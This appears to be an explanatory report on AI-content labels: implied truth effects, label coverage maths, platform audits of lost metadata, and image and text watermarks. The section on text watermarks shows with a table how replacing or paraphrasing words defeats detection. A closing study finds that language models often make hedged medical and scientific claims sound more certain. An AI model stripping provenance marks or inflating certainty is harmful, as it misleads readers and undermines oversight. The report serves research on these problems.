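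It is also often easier to establish where a text came from than whether it is true. A company that runs a model knows immediately that the model produced a text, while experts may need months to find out whether a proof or medical claim in it is right. Origin is easiest to establish when the company adds the label itself. Altay and Gilardi point out that AI detection is unreliable for unlabeled text, and that nobody has settled how much AI involvement should count as AI-generated.

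Origin can be useful evidence of error. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label gives readers a category and no evidence about the particular item, but a category is informative if its members are wrong more often than other items. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI items, 40 of them unsound, and 100 human items, 10 of them unsound, and a label lowers belief in every AI item by 10 points. Of the 50 unsound items, 40 have the label, so belief in unsound items falls by 8 points on average. Of the 150 sound items, 60 have it, so belief in sound items falls by 4 points on average. Discernment across the whole feed therefore rises by 4 points, although readers are no better at telling sound AI items from unsound ones.

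If AI and human items were unsound equally often, the gain would be zero. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the two rates were equal by design, so the label could not help in this way. The calculation also assumes that belief in unlabelled items stays the same. Whether AI items are worse depends on the model, the subject and the human work they are compared with, and the label "AI-generated" gives no information about any of these.

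### "Not checked by a person"

Labels that distinguish "AI-assisted" from "AI-generated" text are more exact about who wrote it and might tell readers more, but a person can help write a text without checking any of it. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in a commenter was 3.69 for a human, 3.39 for a human with AI help, 3.06 for an AI with human help and 2.93 for an AI alone. It was 2.83 when participants were told nothing about the source, so the AI label did not reduce trust compared with no label.

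Lin and Zhang propose adding a statement that nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested this proposal. The nearest tested equivalent is the "not peer reviewed" notice on a *preprint*, a scientific manuscript posted before *peer review*, in which other experts assess it for a journal. Like "unverified", "not peer reviewed" means that a check is missing, not that anything is wrong.

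Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, ran five experiments on how preprint notices affect non-scientists. In two of them, with 204 Germans and 466 Americans, participants rated five findings from psychology and the social sciences as about equally credible whether they were labelled preprints or peer-reviewed articles. In two others, participants first read a paragraph explaining peer review as quality control, and then rated preprints as clearly less credible. The gap was 0.48 points on a seven-point scale when different people rated each kind, and 1.63 when the same people compared the two directly.

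The remaining experiment, with 727 Americans, compared a short notice with a fuller one. Average credibility was 4.65 for peer-reviewed articles and 4.42 for preprints with only a statement that preprints are not peer reviewed. With a three-sentence explanation of peer review, it was 4.39 when the explanation seemed to come from the preprint's authors and 4.31 when it did not. The three preprint groups did not differ significantly, so the short statement may have been enough, which surprised the researchers. But Wingen and colleagues excluded about 300 of the 1,051 people they recruited for failing questions about what they had read, so the result applies to people who had taken in the notice.

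*Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2025) tested a notice in a news story instead. In late 2021, 431 American adults and 837 students read a story about a study of COVID-19 boosters. Some versions called the study a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated. Both groups noticed this, but only the students saw the science as less certain. The notice did not significantly change either group's trust in the scientists, trust in the article or intention to get a booster. Many people may have made up their minds about boosters by then, so the result may not apply to less familiar subjects.

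In the same experiment, Wicke and colleagues varied whether the story stated its claims flatly or hedged them with words such as "may" and "could". The hedged wording made the science seem slightly less certain to the general public, though not to the students. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that hedged wording can sometimes convey doubt to readers who draw no conclusion from a label.

Part of the difficulty is that few people know terms such as "preprint". The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,700 Americans in which only 17 percent of the general public could define "preprint" with some understanding. Adding a definition to a news story barely helped them, though it did help students. *Public understanding of preprints* likewise concludes that "preprint" and "peer review" mean little to the public on their own. Alice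 Fleerackers, who has studied preprint notices, says in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint* that even a brief definition "doesn't seem to move the needle".

Plain wording such as "not checked by a person" should help, but it may not be enough. The notice about outside experts in Wicke's experiment was also plainly worded, and the general public saw the science as no less certain. Readers may need to know what the missing check would have caught. A notice such as "nobody has compared these figures with the original report" tells them what could be wrong and how to check, though nobody seems to have tested wording of this kind.

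The preprint experiments also did not measure discernment. All five findings that Wingen and colleagues used had in fact been published in *Nature* and *Science*, so the notices lowered belief in work that had passed peer review. Even a true notice that nobody has checked an item would lower belief in both sound and unsound items, because it does not distinguish between them. Like an origin label, it could improve discernment by marking a group of items with more errors. It should do this better than "AI-generated", because it would leave out AI output that has passed a check, such as a formally verified proof.

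Readers could easily put too much faith in the opposite label, "checked by a person", especially if the person only skimmed the text. People already overstate peer review, according to a commentary published by PLOS, by calling peer-reviewed articles "validated" or "confirmed", which is more than peer review can establish. Researchers, who do much of the citing and reuse, seem to want more specific information. In *Credibility of preprints*, a survey of 3,759 researchers by Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), evidence that someone had independently verified a preprint's claims ranked among the most important signs of credibility, above information about its authors.

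## How labels raise trust in unlabelled items

A label on one item can also change how people judge the items around it. When some posts in a feed carry warnings, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. Researchers call the resulting rise in belief in unlabelled items the *implied truth effect*. AI labels can produce a similar *implied authenticity effect*, in which images without a label seem more likely to be real. Since platforms label only part of what they should, either effect could cancel some or perhaps all of the benefit of labelling.

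### What readers can infer from a missing label

Readers are partly right to trust an item more because it has no warning. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 items are unsound, and that a platform labels 100 of those and no sound items. The unlabelled group then has 900 items, 300 of them unsound, so the chance that an unlabelled item is unsound falls from 40 percent to 33 percent.

More generally, let q be the share of items that are unsound and c the coverage, here the share of unsound items that carry the label. The unlabelled group contains the unsound items that the platform missed, q(1 − c), and all the sound ones, 1 − q. Together these make up 1 − qc of the total, so

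P(unsound | no label) = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

The table gives the result when 40 percent of items are unsound.

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled item is unsound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 90% | 6% |

Readers who know the coverage are right to trust unlabelled items more, by the amount in the table. But a feed doesn't show the coverage, so readers usually have to guess it. Someone who assumes that the platform catches 90 percent of unsound items will estimate a 6 percent chance that an unlabelled item is unsound. If the platform really catches 25 percent, the chance is more than five times as high. Someone who underestimates the coverage will be too suspicious of unlabelled items, most of which are sound.

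### Warnings on false headlines

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) derived the effect from a model of a rational reader before testing it. The reader starts with some belief that a headline is true, and has some idea of the chance that fact-checkers examine it (k) and the chance that a check gives the wrong verdict (e). A true headline gets no warning with probability 1 − ke, and a false one with probability 1 − k(1 − e). The first probability is larger as long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, so a missing warning is evidence that the headline is true, whatever the reader believed at the start.

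In the summer of 2017, the team recruited 5,271 Americans for the first experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone saw 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out as Facebook posts. In one group, six of the false headlines carried the warning Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The control group saw no warnings.

The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning by about 0.011, and the rise was much the same for true and false ones. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because many people missed the small warning or did not understand it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5 percent said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

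The second experiment, in 2019, used a conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, who had all said that they sometimes shared political content, each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true ones. The instructions said fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines and explained what a missing stamp meant in each group. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing a headline.

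| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

In the second of two experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, when only "FALSE" stamps were used, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, while willingness to share stamped ones fell by 13.7. The rise was nearly half the size of the fall. Averaged over true and false headlines, the rise for unstamped headlines was roughly a third of the stamp's direct effect in both experiments. Leaving a headline unstamped raised willingness to share it about as much as stamping it "TRUE" did.

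Participants were justified, on average, in trusting the unlabelled headlines more. Half of all the headlines were false, but only 6 of the 18 without a warning were false in the first experiment. In the second, only 4 of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, as the formula predicts for 75 percent coverage. The harm is that the false headlines left in the unlabelled group gained trust too, and in the second experiment they gained slightly more than the true ones.

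### AI labels on pictures

AI labels are a weaker basis for this inference because they record where an item came from, not whether it has been verified. If a high share of AI images are labelled, a missing label is good evidence that an image is real. It is evidence that the accompanying claim is true only if AI images accompany false claims more often than other images do.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested for the effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six showed news photographs and six showed images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. A control group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random,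 were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

Both labels lowered belief in labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between them. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. This spillover was about one-fifth of the direct effect, but its confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so the true spillover could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

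Trust in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, while the rise of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images could be due to chance. If the effect falls mostly on real photographs, it is largely a benefit, because people come to believe in events that did happen. However, the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and the researchers say their sample was too small to settle the question.

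Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labelled images made almost no overall difference to how human-made unlabelled AI images seemed. They attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Labels on some images imply that unlabelled ones are authentic, but they also remind people that fakes exist and make them more sceptical of everything. Research on misinformation supports the second effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites a study by Hoes and colleagues in which three kinds of intervention against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

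In the largest test, two survey experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images in political news posts made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi, however, found no spillover from AI labels on text headlines to unlabelled ones. The implied authenticity effect is therefore probably real but small for images. The evidence is weakest for unlabelled AI images, where the effect would do the most damage.

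A missing AI label can also mislead people about genuine images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 news posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI image. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on every AI image, and one saw faulty labels, which were missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly applied to a third of the human-made ones.

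Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, but made them more likely to accept false claims that came with human-made images. Sensitivity, which in signal detection theory measures how well people tell true from false, separately from any general leaning towards one answer, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning either way, that is a fall from about 59 to 58 percent correct answers. Labels slightly reduced an ability that people expect them to improve, though the effect was only just statistically significant.

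This spillover had no rational basis, because exactly half of the claims were false for both kinds of image, so knowing that an image was human-made gave no information about the claim. Poor coverage does not explain it either, since the researchers found no reliable difference on these posts between the group with accurate labels and the group with faulty ones. They suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label every false claim, or that the labels drew their attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as real photographs taken out of context.

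The same experiment suggests that people cannot easily tell by looking whether any AI images are unlabelled. Of those who had seen a label on every AI image, 67.3 percent said afterwards that some had gone unlabelled. That is close to the 72 percent who said so in the group where a third of the AI images had no label. The question was leading, which probably inflated both figures.

People can trust the same text more or less depending on what they believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were looking at a mix of human and AI profiles.

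### When the spillover outweighs the benefit

Pennycook and colleagues warned that warnings would increase overall belief in fake news, and its spread, if they reached fewer than a third of false headlines. The calculation weighs a small effect on many items against a larger one on few. Let d be the fall in belief in an unsound item that gets a label, and s the rise in belief in an unsound item that does not. The average change across all unsound items is

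change = (1 − c)s − cd

This is zero when c = s / (s + d), so labels raise average belief in unsound items when coverage is below that value and lower it when coverage is above it.

The next table applies the calculation to the three experiments that give both effects. LeeYouk supplies two realistic values for coverage, both from the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The audit found that 61 percent of test uploads received a label, but only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried one from the platform. Effects on belief are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and effects on sharing are in percentage points.

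| Experiment | Fall with label | Rise without label | Break-even coverage | Net change at 10% coverage | At 33% | At 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Disputed" warnings, belief | 3.2 | 1.1 | 26% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| "FALSE" stamps, sharing | 13.7 | 6.4 | 32% | +4.4 | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| AI labels on Instagram posts, belief | 9.2 | 1.9 | 17% | +0.8 | −1.8 | −4.9 |

By these figures, labels reduce belief in unsound items at both measured levels of coverage, though only barely at 33 percent in the two headline experiments. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two effects is not enough, because even a small rise in belief could add up to real harm across a lot of unlabelled misinformation. The formula accounts for this by counting every unsound item, but it treats all items as equally harmful. If the most dangerous falsehoods are the hardest to detect, and so the least likely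 to be labelled, the true break-even point is higher.

The results for 10 percent coverage are probably too pessimistic. They assume that a missing label reassures people as much when labels are rare as when they are common, but the experiments measured the spillover with labels on half or three-quarters of the false items. If half of all items are unsound, the formula for a missing label gives an unlabelled item a 47 percent chance of being unsound at 10 percent coverage and a 33 percent chance at 50 percent coverage. A reader who knew the coverage would therefore gain only about a sixth as much confidence from a missing label at 10 percent coverage as at 50 percent.

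For a perfectly informed reader, in fact, labels never backfire. Suppose the reader regards every labelled item as certainly unsound and every unlabelled one as sound with the probability that the formula implies. The reader's average belief in unsound items is then

(1 − q)(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

which is always lower than 1 − q, the belief without labels. With 40 percent of items unsound and 25 percent coverage, it falls from 60 to 50 percent.

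If the reader thinks coverage is g when it is really c, the denominator becomes 1 − qg, and labels raise average belief in unsound items exactly when c is less than q × g. In a feed where 40 percent of items are unsound, a reader who expects 90 percent coverage is worse off with labels if real coverage is below 36 percent. For a reader who expects 50 percent, the threshold is 20 percent. Real people react far less strongly than this imaginary reader, both to labels and to their absence, but the condition shows that labels backfire when people think the labelling is much more thorough than it is.

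Late labels make this more likely. According to a leaked 2017 Facebook email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, a "disputed" tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then the story circulated unlabelled among labelled ones. If a platform eventually labels 60 percent of false posts, but three-quarters of the sharing happens before the label appears, labels cover only 15 percent of shares of false posts. That is below all three break-even points in the table. Coverage also falls when labels disappear as people copy an item.

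Average belief in unsound items is an incomplete measure, because the unlabelled group also contains all the sound items. Increased belief in sound items is useful, since people are often too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, cited in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. In the "disputed" experiment, belief in true and false headlines without a warning rose about equally, so warnings would have widened the gap in belief between true and false headlines whatever share of false headlines carried them. In the "FALSE" experiment, sharing rose by 3.6 points for unstamped true headlines and 6.4 points for unstamped false ones. With those figures, stamps widen the gap in sharing if they reach more than about 14 percent of false headlines, much less than the 32 percent needed to reduce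 the sharing of false ones.

The claim that spillover makes labelling harmful on balance is therefore weak when accurate warnings reach at least a third of unsound items. When they reach fewer, whether labelling does net harm depends on whether people know how incomplete it is, and none of these experiments varied coverage widely enough to show whether people adjust. The 21 experiments that Martel and Rand pooled cannot show this either, because a high proportion of the false posts in them carried warnings. The case against AI labels is stronger, because they also reduce trust in the true items that carry them, and people were slightly worse at telling true from false with these labels even when coverage was complete.

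### Marking items that passed a check

The implied truth effect arises because a missing warning can mean either that an item passed a check or that nobody checked it. A platform can remove the ambiguity by marking the items that passed. If v is the share of sound items that carry a "verified" mark, then

P(unsound | no label) = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − v)]

If a system labels sound and unsound items at the same rate, the unsound share is the same among unlabelled items as among all items, so a missing label gives no information. If it labels sound items at a higher rate, a missing label is a mild warning. For example, if 40 percent of items are unsound and the system labels half of the sound items and a quarter of the unsound ones, half of the unlabelled items are unsound.

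The second headline experiment tested this remedy on a group that saw both kinds of stamp, with v and c both at 75 percent. The implied truth effect reversed slightly. This group shared unstamped headlines less than the control group did, although in theory the missing stamp should have made no difference. Only 16 percent of the group thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 38.3 percent of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps.

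Counting stamped and unstamped headlines together, the table of sharing rates implies the following averages.

| Stamps shown | Would share a true headline | Would share a false headline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 29.8% | 11.1 points |
| "FALSE" only | 44.5% | 21.1% | 23.4 points |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 43.3% | 17.0% | 26.3 points |

Most of the improvement came from the warnings, and the "TRUE" stamps added a little more. But the stamps also made true headlines that nobody had checked score 5.7 points lower than in the control group. Few headlines were affected, because three-quarters of the true ones were stamped. Most true headlines would be affected if fact-checkers could clear only a small share of them.

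It is also uncertain whether the benefit lasts. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that fact-checking research has mostly studied corrections of false claims and has paid less attention to whether effects on true statements last.

For images, Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label as a counterpart to "Verified", and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also makes a case for labelling human-made content. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose signed metadata confirms it. Such marks would remove the doubt about whether an unlabelled picture is real. They would not prevent false claims from being attached to real photographs, and could make those claims more convincing, since people already seem to find a claim more believable when its image is human-made. A wrong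 mark would also be hard to spot, because viewers often cannot tell a generated face from a real one.

"Verified" marks suit AI-written text and proofs better because they record whether an item has been checked. When most of the output is unchecked, marking the few items that passed takes less work than labelling all the others "unverified". If an item loses its mark in copying, it looks unchecked, which is the safer mistake. This works only if readers know that the marks exist and treat unmarked items as unchecked. Someone who sees a single AI-written paragraph in an email, with no marked items around it, has no reason to treat it as unchecked.

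## How labels are lost when content is copied or rewritten

The coverage figures so far describe items where they were first labelled. A label reaches later readers only if something carries it along, commonly a visible caption, signed metadata, a watermark, or hedging words such as "may" or "possibly". Captions, metadata and watermarks on AI output usually record its origin. Hedging words show how sure the writer is, so they are the closest thing to a status label in ordinary prose.

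| Carrier | Screenshot | Download and re-upload | Copy and paste | Translation or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's caption | Survives only if it is in the frame | Usually stays behind | Stays behind unless selected | Lost unless the writer repeats it |
| Signed metadata | Lost | Usually lost | Stays behind in the file | Lost |
| Watermark in an image | Often survives | Often survives | Often survives | Does not apply |
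| Watermark in text | Survives in the wording | Survives in the wording | Survives if the passage is long enough | Usually lost |
| Hedging words | Survive | Survive | Survive if selected | Often weakened or dropped |

### Captions and signed metadata

A platform's caption is usually part of the page around a picture, so it is lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. The second platform then has to work out again that AI made the picture. A screenshot can also leave out the caption. Instagram and YouTube show some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In a sample of 10,722 posts, *Drowning in AI Slop* found that viewers could see 60 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 82 percent of YouTube's without opening the description.

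Text can lose its labels too. OpenAI put its caution about the 722 mathematics manuscripts in notes that accompanied the release, so anyone who forwards a single manuscript separates it from those notes.

Some AI tools add a visible logo to the picture itself, which survives re-uploading but not cropping. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that services for erasing the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video app, appeared online the month the app was released. Viewers can also overlook these logos. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that, of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts identified by hand, 31 had some visible disclosure in the image. In 14 of those 31, the only disclosure was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom-right corner.

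A Content Credential, which is signed metadata under the C2PA standard, can record which tool made a file and when, but it is easy to lose. Its signature lets anyone detect a change to the record, but does not stop software from saving a copy without it. That copy looks the same as a file that never had a record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists ordinary actions that can remove or break the record: uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format and taking a screenshot.

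Many platforms rely on these records to decide what to label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they look for signals attached to a file when an AI tool creates it. Pinterest says it also uses classifiers, programs that try to recognise AI images without any such signal. Once the record is lost, a platform without a good classifier has little evidence that AI made the file.

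### What platforms do with marked files

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice. The notice was in a description that they had to click to see, and it read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI.

Other audits posted many more files and counted how many received a label. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran one in October 2025 and another in March 2026, both on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports an audit that uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools in September 2026 and checked for labels 24 hours later. It posted only the videos to YouTube.

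| Audit | Posts | Share labelled | By platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 33% | Best: Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 items | No overall figure | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 59 | 61% | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Platforms seem to be improving, but the audits used different tools and files, so the rise on Instagram from 14 to 82 percent may partly reflect what the auditors uploaded. Some failures also happened before upload. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images made with its own generator.

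In the September audit, 15 of the 17 files contained a machine-readable signal, and the two that didn't came from a tool called Luma. Without Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 percent, so missing signals explain little of the shortfall. X labelled every file from four of the tools and none from the other six. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although each had a valid Content Credential and TikTok says it checks for them. YouTube also missed its one OpenAI video. In Indicator's March audit, it had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. A single miss may be chance, but it suggests that a platform that has labelled a tool's output before won't necessarily do so again.

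The September auditors downloaded what they could of their posts and checked the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. A picture moved from one platform to another will therefore often lack the record that the second platform looks for. None of these audits passed the same file through several platforms in turn, so the loss at the second and third upload is still unmeasured.

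### Watermarks in images

A watermark has a better chance of surviving because it is part of the content. In July 2026, a fake image of the American senator Mitch McConnell circulated after he went into hospital. Google's SynthID watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But OpenAI warns on its help pages that heavy cropping and compression can make a watermark undetectable.

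A surviving watermark is useful only if somebody checks for it and gets the right answer. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the image contained signs of manipulation with Google's AI tools, but in the third test it said Google's AI had not made the image. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose products generate AI media and found none at seven. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's tool.

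### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might both be reasonable. A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches it more often than chance would explain.

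An example with invented figures shows why length and editing matter. Suppose a text has 400 places where the model had a free choice, and that unmarked text matches the key at half of them and marked text at 60 percent. Unmarked text will then have about 200 matches, typically give or take 10, and marked text about 240. A detector that flags any text with at least 224 matches will wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts and catch 95 percent of marked ones.

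Replacing a word breaks the check at that word and at the next few, because each word choice depends on the words before it. If each choice depends on the previous four words, the check works at a given position only when all five words are unchanged. If a share r of the words is replaced at random, the probability of this is (1 − r)⁵.

| Words replaced | Places still readable | Expected matches | Marked texts caught |
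|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 240 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 231 | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 224 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 213 | 15% |
| 1 in 3 | 13% | 205 | 3% |

Greater length partly offsets the effect of editing. If the marked texts were four times as long, the same method would catch about 99 percent of them with one word in ten replaced. Real detectors are more refined, but they also need longer texts to tolerate more editing.

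### Claude's watermark and its limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that future models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic has since added watermarks to many older models, though the mark may be unreliable on some of them if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

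According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark stays in text when someone copies and pastes it. Anthropic expects that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but that replacing every word will. Heavy editing, paraphrasing, translating or mixing the text into other writing can make the mark undetectable. Google DeepMind (2024) described much the same limits for the original method.

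Some text hardly carries a watermark even before anyone copies or rewrites it. Short passages contain too few word choices. Facts, sums and most code leave the model little freedom, since only one continuation may be correct, as after "2 + 2 =". This makes the reuse of unverified output harder to track, because people often take a figure, a formula or a few lines of code from an AI answer and build on it.

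Translation can also make a watermark misleading about who wrote the original text. If Claude translates a person's article, the translation has Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. If another program translates an article by Claude, Claude's watermark will probably disappear, and any new one will belong to the other program. The same should be true of summaries. A text watermark therefore shows which machine last chose the words, but the claims in the text may have come from somewhere else.

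Rewording a chatbot's medical claim does not verify it, even if the new text no longer counts as AI-generated. Anthropic argues that it is debatable whether text is still AI-generated after a complete rewrite, which is reasonable as a point about authorship.

The watermark adds no visible sign or hidden characters to the text, and only someone with access to Anthropic's detector can test for it. As of December 2026, that detector was in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses with legal duties to check. A reader without access cannot tell a watermarked paragraph from an unmarked one. A platform or email program could run the detector and show the result in a caption, but the next person to copy the text could leave the caption out.

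OpenAI tested how often a detector could find its text watermark, textGrain, in text generated from 500 prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. The detector was set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake. It found the watermark in 42.2 percent of texts in Romanian, the lowest rate, and 69.0 percent in Spanish, the highest, although a stronger setting raised the lowest rates. OpenAI doesn't mention any editing of these texts, so a large share of watermarks may be undetectable even before anyone copies or edits the text. The absence of a detected watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

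### Hedging words

A hedge is visible to any reader and survives a screenshot or a copy and paste, but it can be lost when someone rewrites the sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of what they rewrite. In one case, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible cause of extra space behind a patient's breastbone. In the model's paraphrase, the disease was the cause.

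The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which they chose because they contained a hedge or similar wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the medical ones for patients. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for whichever text came first.

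To test this judge, the researchers had 129 people assess pairs from a set of 240. People often disagreed, but the model's verdicts matched the average human verdict better than a typical person's did (rank correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34). Averages of the model's verdicts are therefore reasonable measurements, though any single verdict is open to dispute.

The table shows how often each model changed the certainty in either direction, and how many increases there were for each decrease.

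| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Medical, paraphrased | Medical, for patients | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
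| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The models changed the certainty in up to 75 percent of rewrites, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama was the main exception, lowering the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science text, but in medical text it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

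The models were most likely to make a sentence more certain when it was cautious to begin with. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences more certain, but made only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones less certain. If a word like "may" serves as a label for an unconfirmed finding, the labels were lost mainly from the findings that needed them.

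Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rewrites in total. In scientific text, most of the change in certainty happened in the first rewrite. In medical text, the share of sentences made more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five. The share made less certain stayed under 15 percent for four of the five models. The medical sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific ones, so there were more such words to remove, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the difference.

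The loss was slower than simple compounding would predict. If each rewrite had made 20 percent of the remaining sentences more certain, 67 percent would have changed after five rewrites. Only 40 percent did, which matches a loss of about 10 percent per rewrite. The first rewrite may have removed most of the hedges that were easy to drop, leaving the harder ones.

Larger models did not solve the problem. When rewriting science as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the much smaller Haiku. But GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1 percent of cases, slightly more than the 44.3 percent for its nano version. Belem and colleagues did not test newer models, which may do better.

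When the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the degree of certainty, changes in certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases of science and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. Increases and decreases also became about equally common, which removed the overall bias towards certainty. However, someone who reads a single rewrite still can't tell whether it has kept the original's caution.

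### Summaries of clinical notes

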